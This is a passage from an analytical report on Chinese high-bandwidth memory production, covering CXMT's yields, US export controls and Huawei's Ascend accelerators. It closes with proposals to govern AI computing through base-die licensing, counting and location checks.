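The loss is about 32%. It would be 26% if only a fifth of the processor dies worked and 41% if half did, because at higher yields each wafer diverted to base dies would have produced more working processors. Raising the stacking yield to 99% per layer would reduce the loss to about 24%, because each failed stack wastes a good base die.

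Base dies for 800,000 accelerators a year would need about 2,600 wafers a month. If SMIC can process 40,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, a round number used only for illustration, base dies would use less than 7% of that capacity. But the same wafers could instead provide processor dies for about 380,000 more accelerators a year.

Those extra processors would be useful only if there were memory to pair with them. Morgan Stanley expects that more than 80% of the AI chips China ships in 2027 will have no domestic HBM, 林 reports. As long as memory is scarcer than processors, SMIC could give up some processor wafers without reducing the number of finished accelerators. But it would gain little, because CXMT is short of good DRAM dies, not base dies.

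At 14 nm, the same order would take 2,300 to 2,400 wafers a month and would not use the 7 nm process. SMIC's 14 and 7 nm processes can share many machines, so the order might still displace some Ascend production. But the loss should be smaller, because a 14 nm wafer needs fewer of the repeated exposures that slow down 7 nm work.

### The controls on CXMT's machines

American rules affect CXMT mainly by limiting the machines it can buy. The United States restricts equipment for Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips, so the effect on CXMT depends largely on which DRAM counts as advanced. According to the law firm Cleary, that definition changed twice within about two months.

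| | Cell area | Memory density | TSVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | no test (the limit was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less) | no test | no test |
| December 2024 | under 0.0019 μm² | over 0.288 Gb/mm² | no test |
| January 2025 | under 0.0026 μm² | over 0.20 Gb/mm² | more than 3,000 per die |

A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if it meets any one of the three tests in the last row.

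The first limit on cell area, 0.0019 square micrometres, was almost equivalent to the old 18-nanometre rule. A conventional cell occupies 6F², where F is the feature size, so it reaches that area when F is 17.8 nanometres. The second limit raised the equivalent feature size to 20.8 nanometres. Both area limits also cover cells with upright transistors, which occupy only 4F². Such a cell with 20-nanometre features would have fallen outside the old rule, but its area of 0.0016 square micrometres is below both limits.

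CXMT's current processes fall well within the definition. If F is about 12 nanometres in G5, each cell occupies about 0.0009 square micrometres, a third of the threshold. In the previous generation, where F is around 16 nanometres, each cell occupies 0.0015 square micrometres. The definition therefore covers the production lines CXMT uses for ordinary phone and server memory as well as HBM.

The test for more than 3,000 TSVs targets HBM. Ordinary DRAM has few TSVs or none, while every HBM die below the top one uses them to carry signals and power for the dies above it. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires and 576 command wires, so its dies would probably have more than 3,000 TSVs once power and ground connections are included.

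The density test alone could miss HBM. A 24-gigabit, 121-square-millimetre HBM3E die stores 0.198 gigabits per square millimetre, just under the limit, because TSVs and wide connections take up space that memory cells could use. A finished stack easily exceeds the limit, but a wafer plant makes single dies. The cell-area test would still catch such a die if it were made on a modern process. The TSV test covers HBM dies with large, older cells, which the other two tests could miss.

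The test applies only to DRAM. A base die has thousands of TSVs but no memory cells, so making one would not by itself make a plant count as an advanced DRAM plant. SMIC's 14 nm process already counts as advanced logic, but a Chinese foundry making base dies on 28 nm lines would cross neither threshold and could keep easier access to foreign machines. Nvidia's 28 nm graphics processors ran their memory at 7 Gb/s per pin in 2014, so even that process might produce a slow but usable HBM4 base die, though it would use considerably more power.

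The December 2024 rule added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software. According to Cleary, the equipment includes machines for etching DRAM, depositing its insulating layers and measuring how accurately layers line up, as well as some of the less advanced DUV lithography machines. CXMT depends heavily on the alignment-measuring and lithography machines for its multi-step patterning. The rule also covers some design software for packages that combine several chips.

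New foreign direct product rules extend the equipment controls to machines made abroad with American technology. CXMT does not appear to be on the Entity List, but according to Cleary, the January 2025 rule covers certain equipment bound for any plant in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not the plant is listed. The rules include exemptions for exporters in a group of allied countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. Whether CXMT can buy a Dutch lithography machine or a Japanese coating machine therefore depends largely on those governments' own rules.

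The controls have not stopped CXMT from growing. Nomura expects its capacity to rise from 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 350,000 at the end of 2026 and about 600,000 in 2030. The controls probably hurt CXMT's yields more than its growth, because it has to run extra steps on machines that are older, less precise or harder to replace.

Chinese toolmakers can fill part of the gap. Zakaria argues that etching and deposition will not hold CXMT back, because Chinese companies already make suitable machines. But he also estimates that China meets only about 15% of its needs for advanced etching and 5% to 10% for deposition. These machines will not help CXMT much until their makers can deliver enough of them, so this part of his argument seems too optimistic.

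### Zakaria's forecast a year later

In an analysis that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in late 2025, Zakaria examines at which generation of HBM the DRAM, the base die and the packaging would each stop CXMT. At the time, CXMT made HBM2 and had a DRAM process equivalent to 1z.

He thought 1z was good enough for HBM3 and that stacking was the main source of delay. With better DRAM made on DUV machines, CXMT could produce HBM3E and HBM4. The base die would become a handicap at HBM4, because CXMT would have to make it either on a memory process, losing an estimated 10% of bandwidth, or on 12 nm logic. HBM4E would face two barriers. It needs 1c DRAM, which he thought required EUV, and a base die made on a more advanced logic process than SMIC could run well.

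| Generation | Zakaria in late 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | possible, with slow progress on yield | late, and CXMT may have skipped it |
| HBM3E | possible without EUV | small-scale production, with speeds closer to HBM3 |
| HBM4 | possible, but held back by the base die | held back more by the yield of DRAM dies and stacks |
| HBM4E | difficult because of both EUV and the base die | still difficult, but G5 weakens the argument about EUV |

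His predicted order of events has held up well. CXMT moved faster than he seems to have expected on DRAM and high-k metal gates, and about as slowly as he expected on stacking. He was too pessimistic about base dies made on a memory process, given Micron's sales, and too optimistic about orders from TSMC, given the foundry rule.

For HBM4, CXMT's obstacles now rank roughly as follows.

1. The yield of DRAM dies comes first. CXMT loses about two-thirds of them before stacking begins, and the lack of EUV makes this harder to fix.
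2. Stacking is next, and could move to first place in stacks of twelve or more layers.
3. The base die is third. A poor one would cost CXMT some speed and power, but it would not stop production.
4. TSVs come last, because CXMT has suitable tools and plenty of capacity.

A better base die would do little to solve the first two problems. CXMT can test base dies before stacking and throw away the bad ones, so base-die yield hardly affects how many DRAM dies it loses. If TSMC supplied perfect 12 nm base dies, CXMT might sell faster HBM4, but not much more of it.

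The ranking changes with HBM4E, at least for designs like Nvidia's that put the memory controller and a much faster link in the base die. A DRAM process could hardly produce such a die, and SMIC would have to use its 7 nm lines or something better. Standard HBM4E is less demanding, at about 12 Gb/s per wire, but Micron is moving to TSMC even for that.

SK hynix took a little over two years to go from its first HBM3E in 2024 to volume production of HBM4 in the third quarter of 2026. If CXMT began HBM3E production in November 2026 and moves at the same pace, it will reach HBM4 around the beginning of 2029. It could be faster, because it can study existing products and its customers will accept almost any HBM it makes. It could also be slower, because SK hynix started with HBM3E that ran at full speed, which CXMT has yet to achieve.

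## Huawei's own HBM

CXMT needs an HBM4-class base die only if its customers want HBM4 speeds through the standard connection. Huawei designs both its Ascend accelerators and their memory, so it can choose a connection to suit the base dies that Chinese companies can make.

### What Huawei has announced and shipped

Huawei announced two types of memory in September 2025. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, called both "proprietary HBMs". The cheaper one, HiBL 1.0, goes into the Ascend 950PR, and the faster one, HiZQ 2.0, goes into the 950DT, which uses the same processor die.

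The 950PR is mainly for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the whole prompt at once. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer token by token. Each chip can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so each byte read requires four operations per token. The 950PR reads memory at 1.6 TB/s and can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a prompt of just over 300 tokens is enough to keep it busy. In decode, each conversation supplies only one token at a time, so slow memory reduces speed much more than in prefill, where it has little effect.

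| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Huawei's latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | first quarter of 2026 |
| 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 960DT | not named | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | first quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | not named | not known | 14.4 TB/s | 2028 |

Xu gave no figures for HiBL. The HiBL figures in the table match 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026), and the 960DT figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Xu originally promised that the 960 would double the 950's memory bandwidth, which would have meant 8 TB/s. The new figure is 20% higher.

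The schedule has moved too. In April, Huawei's slides still put the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026). On 17 September another rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said the 960DT would be ready three quarters early (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*), though "ready" may mean only that the design is finished.

Wang also said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, Huawei's very large linked systems, were already in commercial use at scale. But Xu told reporters at the same conference that the supply of 950PRs was not very large and that SuperPoDs built on the 950DT were still in testing, according to 赵. These statements may both be true, because Huawei also sells SuperPoD servers with the 950PR. On 30 November, 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cited a note in which an unnamed broker expected volume supply of the 950DT at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. So HiBL was shipping in quantity by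 early December, while the public evidence for HiZQ was mostly limited to test systems.

### Who makes the memory

Huawei has not said who makes either type. "Proprietary" describes who designed the memory and says nothing about the factory.

The research group Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, than to conventional HBM. An unconfirmed picture of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. The stronger argument is that CXMT made plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but far too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. LPDDR at a common speed of 8.5 Gb/s would need about 1,500 data wires to deliver 1.6 TB/s. LPDDR needs no base die, so if Epoch AI is right, Huawei's highest-volume accelerator of 2026 doesn't use one.

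HiZQ looks much more like ordinary HBM. Epoch AI, citing Huawei's documentation, reports that the 950DT has four stacks. The 96 GB version has the same bandwidth as the 144 GB version, so it probably has four shorter stacks. If it were a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, it would have 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Four eight-layer stacks of 24 GB would give 96 GB, and four twelve-layer stacks of 36 GB would give 144 GB. Both configurations imply 24-gigabit DRAM dies.

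CXMT is the most likely maker of those dies because no other Chinese company produces DRAM on a comparable scale. An eight-layer version would also suit CXMT, which has more trouble with twelve layers. But this evidence is circumstantial. The press report on customers testing CXMT's HBM3E named Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, not Huawei. Epoch AI assigns 75% of CXMT's 2026 HBM to Huawei, but only as an assumption in its model.

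XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, is the other main candidate to supply the DRAM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The candidates for stacking the DRAM are CXMT, XMC and the packaging company SJSemi.

The evidence about who makes the parts of Huawei's HBM is weakest for the base die. No company appears to have said that it makes the die, and most reports on Huawei's memory don't mention it. CXMT or XMC could make it on their own lines, or Huawei could order it from SMIC. TSMC is not a realistic candidate because US rules bar Huawei from using it.

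### What HiZQ asks of its base die

The four stacks together deliver 4 TB/s, or about 1.0 TB/s each, which is about 19% less than the fastest HBM3E (1.23 TB/s) and roughly half of standard HBM4 (2.05 TB/s). Huawei has not published the number of data wires, but the speed each wire would need can be calculated for the likely interface widths. The stack counts for the 960DT and 970 below are assumptions.

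| | Per stack | 1,024 wires | 2,048 wires | 4,096 wires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, four stacks | 1.0 TB/s | 7.8 Gb/s | 3.9 Gb/s | 2.0 Gb/s |
| 960DT, if eight stacks | 1.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s | 4.7 Gb/s | 2.3 Gb/s |
| 970, if eight stacks | 1.8 TB/s | 14.1 Gb/s | 7.0 Gb/s | 3.5 Gb/s |

Eight stacks is a reasonable guess for the 960DT. With only four, each would have to hold 72 GB, more than the 64 GB that sixteen layers of 32-gigabit dies can store.

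A base die made on a DRAM process can reach every speed in the 950DT's row, as HBM3E and Micron's HBM4 show. CXMT would find the 960DT's memory fairly easy to make at HBM4's width but hard at HBM3E's, because its first HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3. The 970 is the first Ascend that clearly needs more than HBM3E's 1,024 wires. Huawei plans it for 2028, about when CXMT might reach HBM4.

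Modest memory does slow Huawei's chips. If a model fills the memory of a 144 GB 950DT, the chip needs 36 milliseconds to read it once, so it can generate at most about 28 tokens per second for one conversation. Nvidia's Rubin has twice the capacity but, at 22 TB/s, reads all of it in 13 milliseconds. A cluster can make up the difference by spreading a model over more chips, but it then needs more processors, networking and power for the same work.

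### More wires at lower speed

Huawei will describe a custom HBM design on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, the chip-circuits conference. The paper's title lists 64 channels, 4,096 data wires, built-in memory controllers and five layers joined as whole wafers, according to 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. Each channel has 64 data wires, as in HBM4, but the design has twice as many channels.

The extra wires let the base die use slower transistors. At 4 Gb/s each, 4,096 wires carry 2.05 TB/s, the same as standard HBM4. Each wire runs at half the speed of an HBM4 wire, so its driver has twice as long to switch it. Even ordinary HBM3 runs faster, at 6.4 Gb/s per wire. Nvidia's NVHBM appears to use fewer, much faster wires, because Nvidia can get TSMC's best transistors.

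Huawei would have to fit the wider connection's extra wires and circuits into limited space. An HBM4-sized stack is about 11.9 millimetres on each side, so 2,048 data wires leaving from one side need 172 per millimetre, and 4,096 need 344. The interposer must have finer wiring or more layers, and the processor needs twice as many drivers and receivers, which may leave less room for computing circuits. Bonding memory directly above or below the processor would let the wires use the whole face of the chip instead of one crowded edge, but it makes heat and power delivery harder to manage. Epoch AI describes this as one of Huawei's long-term aims.

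Built-in controllers would need more logic than a simple base die has, but not necessarily an advanced process. Yogananda and Li's simulated design added about 7 square millimetres to the base die. Even if an older process needed four times that area, the circuits would take up only a fifth of a die the size of HBM4's.

Bonding whole wafers creates a more serious problem, because it joins bad dies to good ones before anyone can separate them. Suppose four of the five layers are DRAM and the fifth is logic, which the title does not specify. With 85% of the DRAM dies and 90% of the logic dies working, the share of good stacks before bonding losses is

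0.85⁴ × 0.90 = 0.47, or 47%.

At the 35% die yield that Wang and colleagues estimated for CXMT's HBM, the yield of wafer-bonded stacks would be about 1.4%. Spare circuits could rescue some stacks, but wafer bonding suits a mature DRAM process far better than CXMT's present one. Wafer bonding also makes base-die yield matter more, because each bad base die ruins all the memory attached to it.

王 notes that nobody outside Huawei knows whether this design is related to the memory planned for Ascend. It probably isn't HiZQ 2.0, because four layers of 24-gigabit DRAM hold only 12 GB. A 144 GB accelerator would need twelve such stacks, and the 950DT has four, so the dies would have to be much larger. ISSCC requires measurements from working chips, so the paper is good evidence that Huawei has a prototype, but weak evidence about its products.

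A company that adopts a private standard normally also loses the option of buying other suppliers' stacks. Huawei loses less than most companies would, because it cannot legally buy from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron anyway. But CXMT, which has little experience with HBM, would have to make a separate product for Huawei alongside the standard parts for Cambricon and others.

### The stockpile from 2024

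Huawei's accelerators have so far depended mainly on foreign HBM bought before the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each, mostly Samsung's eight-layer HBM2E, and assumes 80% went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in the accelerators Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, which were about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. It also assumes 80% of accelerators survive packaging.

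- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks.
- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million.
- Left for 2026: 2.8 million, enough for 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

The remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Only 150,000 more 910Cs would be possible if Huawei received 70% of the stockpile, compared with 410,000 more if it received 90%.

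Epoch AI raises its estimate to 430,000 because smuggled HBM probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It estimated the amount smuggled from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors suspected of involvement, counting everything above their normal level as illegal HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte. Their revenue could have risen for other reasons, and Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

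It also expects smuggled HBM to supply 80,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026. That works only if HiZQ uses the same connection as standard HBM3 or HBM3E, because a 950DT with a proprietary connection could not take foreign stacks. The old HBM2E stacks are too small and too slow for the 950DT in any case.

Altogether, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026:

| Accelerator | Number | Memory |
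|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | not HBM, probably Chinese LPDDR |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own target, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because half of the total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans for the 950PR. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese and smuggled HBM for every accelerator that needs fast memory.

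### How many accelerators Chinese HBM can supply

The estimate of 240,000 950DTs from Chinese HBM starts with CXMT's wafers. Epoch AI allows for production rising gradually during the year and for five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. These adjustments leave the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers for the year, a quarter of what 30,000 a month would give. At 523 dies per wafer and a 25% overall yield, that makes about 1.5 million eight-layer stacks. After accounting for other buyers' share, XMC's contribution and packaging losses, Huawei could finish about 250,000 accelerators, so the estimate is consistent with CXMT's reported yields.

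The figure of 240,000 accelerators still looks too high for 2026, because no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in late November. Many of them will probably arrive in 2027, unless Huawei has a supplier that outsiders don't know about.

By the same method, memory from about 385,000 CXMT wafers could reach finished accelerators in 2027. The number of accelerators depends heavily on how much memory each one has. The estimates below use overall yields of 25% for eight-layer stacks and 21% for twelve-layer stacks, an 80% packaging yield, and Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets 70% of CXMT's HBM.

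| If all the HBM went into | All buyers | Huawei's 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 950DTs with 96 GB | 1.26 million | 880,000 |
| 950DTs with 144 GB | 700,000 | 490,000 |
| 960DTs with 288 GB | 350,000 | 250,000 |

CXMT may have begun mass production in November 2026, and leaving out wafers started before then lowers every figure by about 18%. Morgan Stanley forecasts that CXMT's output will supply 800,000 accelerators, which is within the range. If Huawei switched early to the 960DT, it would have better accelerators but far fewer of them.

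An estimate from February 2026 shows how easily these sums go wrong. It matched 7 million HBM "dies" to 600,000 chips. With eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield, 600,000 chips need

600,000 × 8 ÷ 0.70 = 6.9 million stacks,

so the figure makes sense only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million actual DRAM dies, at the same yield and eight to a stack, would supply only about 77,000 such chips. The assumption of eight stacks also matters, because it fits the 910C. The same memory supply, counted in stacks, would be enough for 1.2 million 950DTs.

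Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Chinese HBM will support Huawei's production of just under a million H100-equivalents a year, a unit based on the computing speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei's Ascend 960 is about as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so that is roughly a million 960s. Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power. In 2026, most of the gap comes from memory, as Nvidia gets 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. In 2028, Nvidia would get 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing per gigabyte. More Chinese HBM would therefore help Huawei less each year unless SMIC could also supply more or better processors.

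## Proposals to govern AI computing through hardware, applied to the base die

US export controls use the HBM supply chain to hold back one country. Some researchers would use the same supply chain to let governments monitor or limit AI development anywhere, including at home. They focus on hardware because data and software are easy to copy and hide. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that computing power is easier to govern because large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and anyone with access to the machines can count the calculations. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but it relies on the developers' own figures, which hardware controls could help check.

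Proposals to govern AI computing through hardware would have to start from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, but 100 H100s fit in an ordinary shipping container. Following new chips from the factory is therefore easier than searching for them later.

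Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. They consider it feasible to track new chips because so few companies are involved, and they name the three big HBM makers, TSMC, and ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. They do not mention the base die, and no published proposal appears to use it as a point of control. The applications below are therefore inferred from how the parts work.

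### Licensing the foundry or the finished stack

The most comprehensive licensing scheme in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. It combines export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines with limits on production, and would halt any chip factory that inspectors could not track. No government has adopted it. Existing US controls are narrower but already require licences for finished HBM.

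Congress is close to extending US export controls. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. The MATCH Act could affect Chinese HBM because CXMT depends on foreign lithography machines, though neither bill appears to be aimed at HBM parts.

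A government could require a license for HBM either when the memory maker sells the stack or when the foundry ships the base die.

| | Licence for the finished stack | Licence for the base die |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that need it | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | TSMC, and any later foundry that sells base dies |
| Home governments | South Korea, United States | Taiwan |
| HBM covered | nearly all HBM made outside China | about a fifth to a quarter by value now, probably over half with HBM4E |
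| Can it separate one buyer from another? | yes | only if the base die is custom |
| Time until a refusal takes effect | immediate | until the memory maker's stock runs out |

For most purposes, the stack is a better place to apply controls than the base die. A standard base die can end up beside any company's processor, and TSMC cannot tell which. A government that refused to license base dies could reduce the number of stacks SK hynix makes, but it could not decide who gets them. Samsung would not need a licence for its HBM4 base dies, because they stay within the company until they are part of a stack.

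A base-die licence would be useful in two cases. The first is against a company that makes its own stacks and sells them where export controls do not reach. CXMT is the obvious example, but US foundry rules probably already stop it from ordering modern base dies. The second is when the base die is custom. TSMC can tell an NVHBM base die from any other, so a government could restrict memory for one processor design at the foundry.

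The United States can legally claim jurisdiction over both steps through the foreign direct product rule without anyone's consent, but it would need other governments' help to enforce the controls. American officials cannot inspect a plant in Hsinchu or Icheon without the host government's permission, and they depend on local customs records to check what a company shipped. South Korea's cooperation matters most for stacks and Taiwan's for base dies. A scheme that used both would need both governments' cooperation, and either could weaken it by enforcing it slowly. An agreement that also limited Chinese production would need Beijing to admit inspectors to CXMT and SMIC.

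### Counting accelerators by their base dies

Six of the eight proposals include some form of production tracking, and seven include a registry of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a version in which inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. No government runs such a system yet.

Base dies could provide a second count. Every HBM stack has exactly one, so the number of stacks can't exceed the number of base dies. Suppose TSMC recorded shipping 10,000 wafers of base dies to SK hynix in a year. The table below uses the earlier estimates of 446 dies per wafer, a 90% base-die yield and an 89% yield for twelve-layer stacking.

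| | Number | Accelerators with eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| Base dies on the wafers | 4,460,000 | 557,500 |
| Base dies that work | 4,014,000 | 501,750 |
| Stacks that survive bonding | 3,572,000 | 446,500 |

The foundry's records give only the first row, which is a firm upper limit. The other rows depend on figures from SK hynix, which tests the dies itself. The first and last rows differ by 111,000 accelerators. A company that wanted to hide memory would report good stacks as failures, and each percentage point by which it understated its stacking yield would hide about 40,000 stacks, enough for 5,000 accelerators.

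Inspectors could narrow the gap by accounting for base dies as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. They would add the year's deliveries to the opening stock, subtract finished stacks, scrap and closing stock, and ask about any difference. The memory maker would have to keep its failed stacks until someone had counted them. Inspectors should also give little warning, because a company that expects a visit can move chips elsewhere beforehand. Rehman (2026) makes this point about data centres in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and it applies equally to a storeroom of base dies.

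Even careful accounting of base dies would miss small diversions. The strictest of the eight proposals would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which contain about 80 HBM stacks. An error of one percentage point in the yield would amount to 500 times that many. Counting base dies could therefore help rule out the diversion of enough memory for a very large data centre, but not for a small one.

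The ceiling also depends on how many stacks each accelerator uses. With four stacks instead of eight, as in Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the same wafers could supply up to 1,115,000 accelerators. The number of stacks limits total memory bandwidth more firmly than it limits the number of accelerators, because spreading the same stacks over more accelerators adds no bandwidth.

Several things break the link between foundry records and the world's supply of accelerators.

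- **Base dies from memory lines.** Micron's HBM4, all HBM3E from the three big makers and probably CXMT's first HBM4 have base dies that no foundry makes. Inspectors would have to count them at the memory makers' own plants.
- **In-house foundries.** Samsung has foundry records, but the company that keeps them also makes the stacks. They are not an independent check.
- **Stockpiles.** A company could buy base dies before counting began and use them years later. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies bought about 13 million finished stacks before the 2024 control shows how large such a reserve can be.
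- **Scrap and reuse.** Apart from false reports of failed stacks, buyers can remove working memory from old or token processors. The second use would not appear in any production record.
- **Accelerators without HBM.** Huawei's 950PR, for example, probably has no base dies to count.

Counting processors would be simpler than counting base dies, because TSMC's records come close to a direct count of the leading accelerators made outside China. The HBM makers' sales records are a direct count of stacks. Base-die records would be most useful as a check on SK hynix's sales records, because they come from another company in another country. After HBM4E, they could also be used to check Micron's.

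If SK hynix is an authorised designer, the US government may already receive some of these figures in TSMC's quarterly reports on such designers. It will stop receiving them if the Commerce Department makes SK hynix an approved designer, unless the department makes the reports a condition of approval.

### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Proposals for functions built into the chip have advanced further in Congress than production counting has. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted rules under which chips would confirm their location and would not start without a valid licence, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members introduced on 15 May 2025, concentrated on location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate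 version that month.

The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds came from at most

200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres away.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one near a server in Singapore unless someone has copied the chip's key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated this way of checking location on H100s. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, good enough to identify a country but often not a building. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the check also can't show who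 is renting the chip.

The bill does not require this method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. Rehman notes that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement, and limits that requirement to techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

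The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately assured him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but its later actions support his account. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking software (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia has not given a starting date, and the signed replies work only on its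 Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to put the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, though the final text was not public when Scott endorsed them.

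The Chip Security Act does not appear to mention base dies, but it might cover HBM, probably without Congress intending it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the 2025 bill as applying to chips classified under items 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list. If the final law uses the whole of item 3A090, which includes HBM sold on its own, SK hynix might have to show that stacks shipped from Korea to a packaging plant in Taiwan or Malaysia had not been diverted. A loose stack cannot respond to a server's location check, so the company would have to rely on audits or inventories. This might be useful, given the reports of Samsung memory reaching China attached to token processors.

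### An identity key or a lock in the base die

Researchers have proposed far more ambitious functions for processors. In one design, FlexHEG, a second, smaller processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and checks every instruction and data transfer against agreed rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such modules to build an international "pause button", with licences that expire and limits on the number of calculations. Another design, which Ansari describes, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the processor. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Neither design has a working prototype that meets the standard a treaty would require.

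A base die could hold something simpler, such as a secret key that identifies the stack. HBM already has a slow test port through which the processor can read a stack's maker and serial number, but anyone can copy a serial number. If the base die held a key, it could sign a random number sent by the processor, which could then check the signature against the maker's public records. Investigators who found a smuggled accelerator could then trace each stack to its original buyer.

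The circuit would fit easily. At 34 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate used earlier for a 12 nm process, a block of 40,000 transistors would occupy about 0.001 square millimetres. A circuit 100 times larger would still fit in the die's empty space. The circuit could probably be made on a memory process too, because a key check does not need fast transistors. The move to foundries makes an identity key easier to design but is not required for one.

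A key identifies memory but does not stop anyone from using it. That would require a pairing check between the stack and the processor, with the base die blocking access to the memory if it did not recognize the processor. If only Nvidia's processors enforced the check, a smuggler could still pair Nvidia's memory with a Huawei processor, because Huawei would leave the check out.

The memory maker would ship each HBM stack locked. The packaging plant would get permission to pair it with a particular processor, and the base die would then check for that processor each time the accelerator started. This would add work for the companies involved but have little effect on legitimate owners, because nobody swaps the HBM in a finished accelerator.

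- **Designers** would have to build a lock that controls the PHY or the memory commands, since a standard base die relays whatever arrives. They would also need a test mode that works before pairing, and an attacker would try to use that mode to get past the lock.
- **JEDEC** would have to agree on a common start-up procedure. Otherwise a processor designer would need to support a different lock from each memory maker.
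- **Customers** would have to register their processors and accept another possible fault. If one lock in 10,000 failed, about 0.08% of eight-stack accelerators would be affected, or 800 in every million, and each failure could waste a whole package.

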